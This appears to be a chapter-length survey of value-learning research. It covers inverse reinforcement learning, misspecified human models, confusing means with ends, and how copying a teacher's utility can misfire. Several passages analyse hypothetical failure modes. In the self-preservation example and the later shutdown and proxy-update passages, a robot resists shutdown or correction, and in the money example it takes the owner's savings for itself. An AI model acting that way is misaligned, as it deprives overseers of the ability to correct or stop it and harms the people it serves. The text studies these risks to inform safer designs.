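Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In what he called the "easy goal inference problem", the student has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the human wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open even with these advantages.

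Christiano starts from the purpose of inferring goals, which is to do better than the expert. If the student only has to match her, it can keep improving its predictions of her behaviour, but even perfect predictions would only let it imitate her. To outperform her, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, which is why he says the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

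Using the electric kettle improved on Ines's routine only because she had forgotten about the kettle. If she had remembered it and disliked it, the robot would have been wrong to use it. Ines heats water on the stove in both cases, so a model that predicts her behavior perfectly doesn't show which case is true.

The noisily rational model would probably misjudge her preference because it treats her mistakes as independent. If the robot assumes that she considers both kettles every morning, it counts each morning at the stove as new evidence that she prefers the stove. After thirty mornings it is practically certain, even though she forgot only once and never looked in the cupboard again.

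Christiano doubted that writing down how humans depart from rational choice would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it is usually judged by predictive accuracy, which doesn't distinguish the good part of a decision from the bad part. He also suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question wasn't well defined. If we asked what the human brain is optimising, the best principled answer might be reproductive success, which isn't what we wanted to know.

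He still thought that inferring goals was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and that it already worked in narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. Designing a city or running a company probably isn't such a domain. In his version, the student also observes what users say and asks them questions. The robot could learn about the kettle that way, but the method helps less when Ines herself doesn't know whether something is a mistake.

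### How much a small error matters

No model of a human will be perfect, and even a nearly correct model can still give a badly wrong utility function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they could construct a teacher who differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the squared error in the student's inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

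In a simplified version of their example, a teacher picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ determines whether she prefers low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). She picks 0.9, and the student infers that θ is near 1. The student's model of her choices is correct except that if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, she still hardly ever picks from it, so the model is almost right. But since she did pick from it, the student should have concluded that θ is below 0.001.

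Hong and colleagues thought that such a teacher was unlikely in practice, because her bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the student happened to observe. They also proved a more encouraging result. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) × D

where D measures how far the assumed model is from the teacher's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she visits. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) The constant c comes from the main condition, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. If you prefer chocolate to vanilla, for example, better chocolate won't make you choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition.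 They also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which is usually false even when the student has the right model.

When a teacher has false beliefs about the effects of her actions, the bound on D is proportional to her error, but the multiplier can be large. It is 400 with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Improving the model therefore lowers the bound, but the bound may be very high to begin with.

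The experimental results were more encouraging than the bounds. In small grid worlds, simulated teachers underestimated how often they would slip, or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the student had to infer where the pad was. Ten people gave demonstrations, but they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a student that assumed they were skilled pilots could easily misplace the pad. Hong and colleagues then moved the student's model step by step from a near-optimal pilot towards a policy trained to imitate these people, and the error in the inferred reward shrank. However, the student had only one unknown number to infer, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the correct one. A better understanding of human psychology may not improve a model so directly.

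*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors are harmless. It first counts an error as harmless if the inferred reward still has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. Under this standard, a student that assumes a perfectly optimal teacher can't tolerate any error in that assumption. The noisily rational model tolerates much more error, giving the right optimal policies as long as the teacher sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the student must also rank all the other policies correctly, the noisily rational model can be wrong only about β, and a model based on maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about its randomness parameter.

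None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of what actions do. Suppose Ines can have instant coffee now, worth 6, or wait one step for ground coffee, worth 10. She is impatient, with γ = 0.5, so the ground coffee is worth only 5 to her when she chooses. With β = 1, she picks instant 73% of the time. A student that knows the value of instant coffee but assumes γ = 0.9 solves 6 − 0.9x = 1 and concludes that ground coffee is worth 5.6. When it can later serve either one immediately, it brings instant coffee, so Ines gets 6 instead of 10. This error is worrying because, as Skalse and Abate observed, researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

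Requiring exactly the same optimal policies is strict, because it rules out a slightly wrong discount factor even if the resulting error is small. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate therefore measured the size of the error. Their distance measure compares two reward functions after removing differences in shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when both reward functions rank all policies the same way, and it is at most 1. They concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

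They also criticised the measure Hong and colleagues had used. A harmless change of scale can count as an enormous error by that measure. And if the rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of policies. A small error in the parameters therefore does not guarantee low regret. Hong and colleagues had conceded that some environments amplify small disagreements between the true and inferred rewards. The two groups do not really contradict each other, since one looked for guarantees and the other also looked at a few natural cases. But a designer who wants to rely on the optimistic bound would first have to show that its conditions hold for people, which nobody in this exchange has done.

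It seems worth finding out what kind of mistakes a teacher makes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared students that knew the teacher's type of irrationality with students that always assumed noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the differences between types of irrationality. In one grid world, a short-sighted teacher heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further away. A student that assumes she has seen both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

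### Teachers who care about risk

A teacher can also violate the assumptions of the standard models without making a mistake. These models assume that she maximises her *expected* total reward, so a certain 50 euros and a 50% chance of 100 euros are equally good. Many people would disagree. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of a person who can take 50 euros for certain or a 50% chance of 200. A cautious person might take the 50 euros if she has earned nothing so far but gamble if she already has 100. A model in which her choice depends only on the current options can't represent this, because the options are the same both times.

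Lazzati and Metelli added a third component to the model, between the reward and the planner. The teacher maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps and U is an increasing curve that describes her attitude to risk. They call U a utility function, in a narrower sense than in the copying rule, as it applies only to the total reward. If U is the cube root, for example, a person with nothing gets 3.7 from the safe option and 2.9 from the gamble. If she already has 100 euros, the figures are 5.3 and 5.7, so she gambles.

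A student that ignores U has to attribute the teacher's caution to the reward. When she takes the safe 50 euros, it concludes that 200 euros are worth less than twice as much to her as 50. It may then prefer three separate payments of 50 euros to a single payment of 200, which would give her 50 euros less.

The student must also infer the utility function U, and the teacher's choices determine it only partly, even when the student knows the reward. In an example by Lazzati and Metelli, a choice between two actions shows only that U(1.5) is at most (U(2) + 2U(1))/3, which many curves satisfy. Lazzati and Metelli focused on learning U when the reward is known and left the harder problem of learning both for later work. If nothing in the environment is random, U doesn't affect which policies are best, so the student can ignore it.

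### Mistaking means for ends

People also choose things because of what those things lead to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, they are an end, and her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, they are only a means, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

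We might expect a student that confuses the two to do no great harm, since it would at least value the steps that lead to the goal. Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which a slight confusion leads to the worst possible result. It has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
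- The goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to always move on, which earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 1.1 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there, which earns an average of −1.

Marklund and colleagues defined confusion in terms of the *value* V(s) of a state, which is the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average if the agent starts in s and acts optimally. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point,

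r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V

where β is between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the β of the noisily rational model. The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. With the numbers above, its value is 16.8 points higher than that of the common state.

With β = 0.2 and the value of the common state set to 0, the learned reward is 0 in the common state, −0.8 + 0.2 × 16.8 = 2.6 in the instrumental state and about 19.8 at the goal. An agent that always moves on earns an average learned reward of 1.3 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state, while an agent that stays in the instrumental state earns 2.6 per step. The student therefore stays, and the human gets −1 at every step from then on.

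With these numbers, any β above about 0.13 has the same effect. For a large M and a small ε, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. The instrumental state is worth almost as much as the goal, so the student collects about βM − 1 per step by staying there, but only about εM per step by making trips to the goal. If M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of just over 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of confusion β*, however small, every policy that maximises the learned reward gets the worst possible true average, −1, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof uses ε < β*/3 and M > 9/β*², which are stricter conditions than the example needs.

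The confusion resembles potential shaping, but the conflated reward gives the student credit for every step it waits in a promising state, while shaping gives it none for waiting. The link to shaping also explains a finding by Knox and colleagues (2024), discussed by Marklund and colleagues, that the optimal policies don't change if a student mistakes an action's *advantage*, meaning how much worse it is than the best action, for its reward. They stay the same because the advantage is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. However, agents that learned only an approximation of the advantage did poorly in tests.

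A common way of learning rewards can produce the harmful kind of confusion. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the student assumes she judges each clip by its total reward. Marklund and colleagues modelled a person who also considers how promising the final state is. They proved that the learned reward is V plus a constant if the data are unlimited, each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. This is complete confusion (β = 1). In the three-state example, it leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only 1.08 for ε = 1/15. With longer clips, the student learns a mixture of reward and value.

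The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubted that a reward learned in practice would be an exact mixture of r and V. They expected similar trouble wherever the agent can't visit highly rewarding states often and can easily stay in or return to states that are promising but unrewarding in themselves. Many tasks don't have both properties. If Ines could drink coffee every minute without any drawback, her robot would have little reason to stop at hot water.

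An agent trained on a learned reward got stuck in this way in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but reaching the key would have ended the level and any further reward. It stayed on the top rung instead. Marklund and colleagues also imagined an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the AI therapist's learned reward includes points for each short success, it may do best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient stops coming. The same could happen when a person wants an AI system to shut itself down. If the system earns points for steps towards shutdown, it has a reason to keep taking those steps and stay on.

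## Whose wants the copied utility serves

A student that infers its teacher's utility function perfectly can still act against her if it is wrong about who should get the things she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this as its first objection to using IRL for value alignment. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, often shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn this by IRL, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper describes the flaw as obvious and easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of optimising the human's reward, which is the idea behind the assistance game. A designer who keeps the copying rule has to fix the problem in the copied utility function.

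### Two ways to copy a want

Describe an outcome by two entries, x_T for what happens to the teacher and x_S for what happens to the student. The student's estimate of the teacher's utility is then û_T(x_T, x_S), with her own situation in the first place. The copying rule allows two versions:

Literal copy: u_S(x_T, x_S) = û_T(x_T, x_S)

Self-referring copy: u_S(x_T, x_S) = û_T(x_S, x_T)

If a robot copies the utility function of its teacher, Ines, who cares only about having her own cup of coffee, worth 10 points, the result depends on the kind of copy. A literal copy keeps Ines as the beneficiary ("Ines has coffee"), so the robot gets 10 points when she has coffee. A self-referring copy puts the robot in her place ("I have coffee"), so it gets 10 points when it has coffee itself.

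When Ines makes her own coffee, she is both the person acting and the person who benefits, so "Ines has coffee" and "whoever is acting has coffee" describe her goal equally well. An observer who correctly estimates her utility function from watching her still can't tell which version to adopt. The two versions differ only when somebody else starts acting on the function.

A designer may make this choice without noticing. If the robot learns from a ceiling camera that tracks people by name, it will probably end up with a reward for coffee in Ines's hands. If it learns from a camera on her forehead, the reward is for a cup in front of the camera, and when the robot applies that reward to its own camera, it tries to get the cup for itself.

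The self-referring copy is often the right one. Abbeel and Ng's driving student learned to value a safe distance and a reasonable speed for the car it was driving. With a literal copy, the student would have wanted the teacher's car to stay in its lane and would have had no direct interest in whether its own car did. Researchers take the self-referring reading for granted for skills like this, and it does no harm as long as the passengers' welfare depends on how the student's car behaves.

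### One cup and two cups

Suppose there are only enough beans for one cup, and the robot has a body that can drink. With the literal copy, handing the cup to Ines is worth 10 and drinking it is worth 0, so the robot hands it over. With the self-referring copy, the values are reversed, so the robot drinks the coffee, Ines gets nothing, and the regret is 10.

Now suppose there are enough beans for two cups, and a second cup is worth nothing to anyone who has already had one. The robot with the literal copy gives Ines a cup. The robot with the self-referring copy drinks one cup and has no use for the other, so it may well leave the second cup on the table, where Ines finds it. She gets her coffee in both cases, so the regret is 0.

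A tester who supplies plenty of beans and checks only whether Ines got her coffee will pass both robots. Testing on ordinary mornings isn't much safer. If the beans run short on one morning in twenty, a trial of twenty mornings has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no shortage, so the tester needs to create one on purpose.

Other wants differ in how often the two copies conflict:

- **Money.** Every euro in the robot's account is a euro that isn't in Ines's, and few people reach a point where more money is worth nothing to them. A robot that manages her savings under a self-referring copy has a reason to move them to itself on any day of the year.
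- **Safety.** On a normal day both copies keep away from fires. They conflict when there is a fire and time to get only one of them out, which is the case nobody wants to stage.
- **Status.** If Ines wants to be the best chess player in her club, there is no second cup. The literal copy helps her win, perhaps by losing to her on purpose, while the self-referring copy tries to beat her.
- **Self-preservation.** Ines looks both ways before crossing the road. Under the literal copy, the robot keeps her alive and values its own survival only as far as that helps her. Under the self-referring copy, it wants to keep running and has a reason to stop her from switching it off.

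The most worrying want a learner could copy is the teacher's desire to stay alive, because nearly every human teacher has it and it shows in almost any demonstration. For example, even a teacher who is only making coffee keeps her sleeve away from the flame.

### Why the literal copy isn't always right

Designers cannot require the literal copy for everything except driving and similar skills, because a single teacher usually has wants of both kinds. Suppose a nurse on ward 3 wants her patients to get their medicine on time, wants her salary, and wants to sit down after eight hours on her feet. A robot learns from her and goes to work on ward 4. With a literal copy, it cares about the patients on ward 3 and neglects its own. With a self-referring copy, it looks after ward 4 but also wants a salary and a chair. The hospital would like the robot to adopt her concern for "my patients" as a concern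 for its own, but leave the salary and the chair to her.

The robot therefore needs a translation for each want, and some wants have no obvious one. Ines's concern for her baby depends on a relationship that the robot doesn't have. Her hunger depends on a body, and someone has to decide whether a low battery is the equivalent. Other wants depend on who does the task. If Ines loves reading the baby to sleep, a robot that has learned only the goal "the baby has heard a story" will take over the reading. It would serve her better by doing the dishes while she reads.

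The teacher's actions also reflect what she wants for other people. Suppose she makes two cups every morning because her husband, Tom, drinks one. The robot could conclude that she likes having two cups made, and would then make two even when Tom is away. To avoid this, it has to separate what she wants for herself from what she wants for him.

### Separating self-interest from concern for others

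Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to make this separation by watching agents in groups of different people. In their model, agent i in a group of n acts on the reward

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (average of r_k over the other n − 1 agents)

Here r_i is the agent's *intrinsic reward*, what it wants for itself, and λ_i is its *altruism level*. An agent with λ_i = 0 is selfish. At λ_i = 1 it gives the others' average welfare the same weight as its own, and at λ_i = −1 it cares as much about harming them as about helping itself.

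The altruism level λ determines which robot drinks the last cup. Suppose Ines cares whether the robot gets coffee, so her utility is 10 if she drinks the cup and 10λ if the robot does. With λ = 0.2, the robot with the self-referring copy values its own cup at 10 and hers at 2, so it drinks the coffee, while the robot with the literal copy gives it to Ines. If λ is above 1, as with a host who always gives a guest the last cup, the self-referring robot gives Ines the coffee and the literal one drinks it, because Ines would prefer that. Whether this is good for Ines depends on whether her good includes her generosity. A student that knows r and λ separately could adopt only r and serve what she wants for herself.

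Observing one fixed group isn't enough for this separation. Villin and Dimitrakakis assumed that all the agents are noisily rational and respond to one another in equilibrium. They showed that even when the observer knows everyone's altruism level, the intrinsic rewards can be determined only up to potential shaping. Their main theorem concerns n + 1 agents, each of whom the observer watches in two different groups of n. If every agent's partners behave differently enough between the two groups, the observer can determine all the altruism levels exactly and each intrinsic reward up to an added constant. For a two-player game, this takes only three people and three pairings.

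To see why the second group helps, suppose the robot overestimates how much Ines cares about others. It can still predict her behaviour with Tom by adjusting its estimate of what she likes, but the adjustment depends on what Tom enjoys. Ines's sister enjoys other things, so the adjusted estimate makes wrong predictions when the sister visits. The robot also has to learn what Tom and the sister want, so the theorem requires two groups for everyone.

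In the main experiment, simulated agents played random three-player games with 512 states and 5 actions. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. Villin and Dimitrakakis scaled the errors so that random guessing scores 1. Their preferred method first infers the agents' policies and then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. Its error in estimating altruism levels was 0.024 when the trajectories came from four groups and 0.352 when they all came from one. Its error in estimating intrinsic rewards was also about seven times smaller with four groups. Two existing methods, each learning from a single group, had altruism errors of 0.855 and 3.313, so one was barely better than guessing and the other was much worse.

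The benefit of varied groups depended on the method, though. Villin and Dimitrakakis's second method assumes the exact model of choice that generated the demonstrations, and its altruism error was only 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. It was less reliable in four-player games, and nobody has an exact model of how humans choose.

The other experiment tested what happens when an AI system acts on the inferred wants. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. One wanted to deliver dishes, another to cook them, and the third wanted both. All were selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After 1,000 trajectories, an AI partner took one chef's place. It pursued that chef's inferred intrinsic reward plus λ times the remaining chef's. The experimenters set λ to values between −8 and 8. The AI therefore adopted a self-referring copy of the chef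 it replaced, but with a new level of concern for the colleague.

Villin and Dimitrakakis compared the remaining chef's results with those she would have got with a partner given the true rewards. The error was 0.025 when the AI partner had learned from all three pairs of chefs, 0.330 when it had learned from only one pair, and 0.450 with one existing method. With that method, raising λ didn't help the chef and sometimes made her worse off. A large weight on someone's welfare is dangerous if the estimate of that welfare is wrong, because the partner then works harder for something the person doesn't want.

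These results depend on strong assumptions. The agents already know what the others want, each agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, and its altruism level is the same towards everyone. Under the last assumption, Ines would have to care as much about a stranger as about her baby, which rules out the relationships that make translation difficult. Villin and Dimitrakakis also conceded that the theorem's condition on the groups is hard to verify in practice and that an observer can't freely choose agents to satisfy it. All the agents were simulated, so the experiments don't show that the method can recover a real person's concern for others.

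### Students that also care about themselves

So far the copied utility has replaced whatever the student wanted before. Another family of designs lets the student keep its own reward r_S and adds the other agent's welfare:

u_S = w × r_S + (1 − w) × r̂_T

The weight w measures the student's selfishness. At w = 1 the student ignores the other agent, and at w = 0 it adopts a literal copy of r̂_T.

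Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, estimated the other agent's welfare without observing its choices. Their student imagines swapping places with the other agent and evaluates that situation by its own standards. This is the same swap that produces the self-referring copy, but in the opposite direction, because the student projects its own values onto the other agent.

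In one test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. In a collision, either could harm the other, depending on which was above or to the right. A selfish robot had a good reason to harm the cat, because this removed the only danger on the grid. Robots with lower values of w harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming it. In a second test, a robot collected batteries that a human could also use, and each extra battery was worth less to the robot than the one before. Bussmann and colleagues reported fewer bad side effects there too.

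The swap works for collisions because a collision is bad for both the robot and the cat. It would fail for coffee, because a robot that gets nothing from coffee would conclude that Ines doesn't either. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledged that many rewards are specific to an agent or a task, and they did not settle which rewards a student should project onto which agents. Their robot also needed to know where the cat was even when it couldn't see the cat.

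In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023) criticised the assumption that the other agent has the student's values, and tried to learn a translation instead. In their example, a person who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice sees someone else enjoying liquorice, and can understand that pleasure by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. Similarly, a neural network changes the scene the other agent faces until the student would choose the same action. If the student likes green pellets and the other agent goes left towards a red one, the network swaps the colours. A penalty on unnecessary changes keeps the network from altering the walls and floors, and a person can check the translation by looking at the altered scene.

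The student then evaluates the altered scene with its own value function and derives a reward for the other agent from the result. It combines this with its own reward in a weighted sum, which Senadeera and colleagues call a *sympathetic reward*. The weight w depends on how much is at stake for each agent. In one of their games, the other agent is stuck behind a door that only the student can open, by pressing a button at some cost to itself. A purely selfish student has no reason to press it. Senadeera and colleagues reported better performance with their translation across helpful and hostile games.

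The translation also puts both rewards on a similar scale. IRL doesn't fix the scale of r̂_T, and a weight of one half means little if one reward runs to 10 and the other to 1,000. But the translation gets this common scale by treating the other agent's red pellet as worth about as much as the student's green one. Someone desperate for liquorice and someone who mildly prefers it may take the same path, and the student would assume that both want it as much as the student wants chocolate. *EMOTE* offers a sensible convention for comparing the two rewards, but it doesn't measure how strongly the other agent wants something.

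Two agents' aims can also be combined without a weighted sum. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes inferring the other agent's policy from the environment, without labels marking which part of the environment is an agent, and joining that policy with the student's own.

### When the student's preferences get in the way

A student with its own preferences may be unwilling or unable to do what the teacher shows it. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave the examples of a vegetarian who watches a robot cook roast chicken, and a self-driving car that prefers motorways for safety but sees demonstrations of the most fuel-efficient route. Their student, like Abbeel and Ng's, tries to match the teacher's feature totals, but it is also penalized for violating its own preferences.

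The test used a grid where a star was worth 1 point, a plus 0.9 and a dot 0.2. The student disliked being near certain coloured squares, which lay close to the stars and pluses. One teacher ignored these preferences and demonstrated the best policy, which goes to the stars. The other planned its demonstrations around what the student was willing to do. The table shows the average reward the student earned afterwards, by the teacher's standard.

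| Features the student prefers to avoid | Teacher ignores them | Teacher allows for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

With two such features, the student learned almost nothing useful from perfect demonstrations, because they led to places it wanted to avoid. A teacher that took the student's preferences into account could show it the pluses instead and recover 90% of the reward. Even so, the last column falls steadily as the student's preferences rule out more of the grid. The preferences the student keeps reduce what the teacher can get, though a designer may accept that loss if the preference is for safe roads.

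The teacher doesn't have to know the student's preferences in advance. In a separate test, where the student treated its preferences as firm limits, a teacher that ignored them achieved 3.94 and one that knew them achieved 7.62. A teacher that didn't know them at first, but adjusted its demonstrations after seeing each response, ended at 7.64.

In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), the student learns from a teacher without inferring her reward function. It watches a few short demonstrations, each with a signal for whether the outcome was good or bad. Later, whenever its own behaviour closely resembles one of them, it adds a bonus or penalty to its own reward. The student uses the teacher's judgement to learn what to fear or seek for its own sake, and the teacher gains nothing directly when the student stays out of danger.

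In one simulated test, the student had to walk along a pavement, and the environment gave no penalty for fatal mistakes, which ended the walk. With 26 demonstrations of what to avoid, it survived for an average of 142 steps, compared with 117 without them. In a driving game, 26 demonstrations of driving in the centre of the lane raised its survival from 33 steps to 88. However, its reward from the game fell from 4.66 to 1.36, because the game rewarded covering track quickly and the demonstrations showed cautious driving.

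Sanchez and colleagues regarded this as a trade-off rather than a failure. Their method is supposed to let the student's own reward prevail when it conflicts with the signal borrowed from the teacher, but in the driving game the borrowed signal supplied 46.5 of the student's 47.9 points. The student had kept its own reward function but mostly acted on the teacher's approval. It also couldn't unlearn a stored fear, even if its own experience showed there was nothing to fear.

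## When the copied utility leaves something out or weighs it wrongly

A household robot has ten hours a week to divide between cooking for its owner, Ines, and tidying her flat. If it cooks for *a* hours and tidies for *b* hours, its work is worth √*a* + √*b* to her, so each extra hour of either job helps less than the one before. The flat was always equally tidy while the robot was learning from Ines, so the robot found no evidence that she cares about tidiness and copied her utility function as √*a*.

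The robot starts with four hours of each job and two hours to spare. It puts the spare hours into cooking and then takes hours away from tidying:

| Cooking (a) | Tidying (b) | Copied utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The copied utility rises in every row. Ines also gains at first, because the spare hours weren't doing her any good, so anyone who checked after the robot's first change would have thought it was doing a good job. With nine hours of cooking, she is still as well off as at the start. The last hour raises the copied utility by 0.16 but lowers hers by 0.84. The best division, five hours of each, would give her a utility of 4.47, so the robot's final regret is 1.31.

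### When an omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by L attributes, all of which a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for her but uses up more of a shared resource, so some combinations are out of reach. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot optimises a *proxy*, a utility function that replaces the true one and depends on fewer than L attributes. Their only assumption about how the robot works is that it keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

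If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and get a higher score. This is why tidying ends at zero hours in the table.

The harm from leaving out an attribute depends on how low that attribute can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. If the world starts at x = y = 3, a robot that counts only happiness moves it to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25. If the example is changed so that beauty can fall to −10, the robot lowers it that far, even though this frees only enough resources to raise happiness from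 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility drops to −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, true utility would drop to about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under one condition, every incomplete proxy carries this risk. For any utility level u, however low, and any attribute missing from the proxy, the robot eventually brings true utility down to u or less if the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. This holds whatever method of optimisation the robot uses. The condition is that for every u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is *compact*, meaning roughly that if you keep moving in any one direction, you eventually run out of resources or reach a state worth less than u.

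Diminishing returns and rising costs both help to satisfy the condition. It fails in an example by Neth, where the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the person's true utility is x + 2y and the robot's proxy is y. Each unit the robot moves from x to y always takes away 1 unit of her utility and adds 2, so the robot does no harm even though it ignores x completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 3 and the other two at 6 (invented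 numbers). Utility then starts at 18, rises to 19.5 while the system uses up spare resources, and falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being go to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers were mostly positive but questioned whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The model does assume a robot that never stops and a person who never intervenes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered what happens without those assumptions.

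### Limiting impact and updating the objective

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot has to leave every attribute missing from the proxy as it found it, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. With tidying fixed at four hours, Ines's robot would stop at six hours of cooking, giving her a utility of 4.45 out of a possible 4.47. But the robot would have to avoid affecting things it doesn't know she cares about, and there may be a great many. They expected this to remain hard to do reliably.

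The other remedy is to update the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot could cut tidying from four hours to none in exchange for one extra minute of cooking before she could react. In the worst case, the best she can do is switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore added the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it wastes no resources and gives up an attribute missing from the proxy only to gain as much as possible of one the proxy includes.

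The person can then choose the proxy by *sensitivity*, which is how much utility an attribute adds per extra unit of resources. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small increases in the proxy also increase the person's true utility. Suppose the robot starts with one hour of cooking and eight of tidying, which gives Ines a utility of 3.83. An extra hour of cooking is worth far more to her than an extra hour of tidying, so √a is a good proxy for the moment. The robot spends the spare hour on cooking, then moves hours from tidying to cooking until it reaches five of each. If Ines replaces the proxy or stops the robot at that point, her utility is 4.47. The guarantee holds only if she acts before the robot moves too many hours to cooking, so the robot must change things slowly compared with how often she checks.

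Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else alone, the process converges to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that this requires the assumptions behind both remedies, which are each hard to meet.

A student that has adopted its copy of the teacher's utility function also has a reason to resist updates to it. For example, Ines's robot expects a score of 2.45 if she stops it at six hours of cooking and 3.16 if she doesn't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted that their remedy works only if the robot doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy. This is one reason for designing robots that remain uncertain about their objective.

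Neth doubted the remedy for a more basic reason. To know which attributes are most sensitive, the person has to measure all of them and how much each contributes to true utility. If she could do that, she wouldn't need a proxy. He described a less demanding strategy, which is to build the best proxy available, stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better one. Ines would only have to notice that her life had stopped improving. The strategy doesn't guarantee any gain, since a robot that started at six hours of cooking and four of tidying would make her worse off with its first move. But it would limit the damage, and it seems the most realistic of these options for an ordinary household.

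### A better account of when proxies fail

Neth agreed that optimising a proxy is often harmful, but he thought compactness was the wrong explanation. Compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the theorem applies only if some attribute can fall low enough. In his example with happiness and beauty, a world that starts at x = y = 2 is worth 4, and the robot that ignores beauty raises its value to 4.25.

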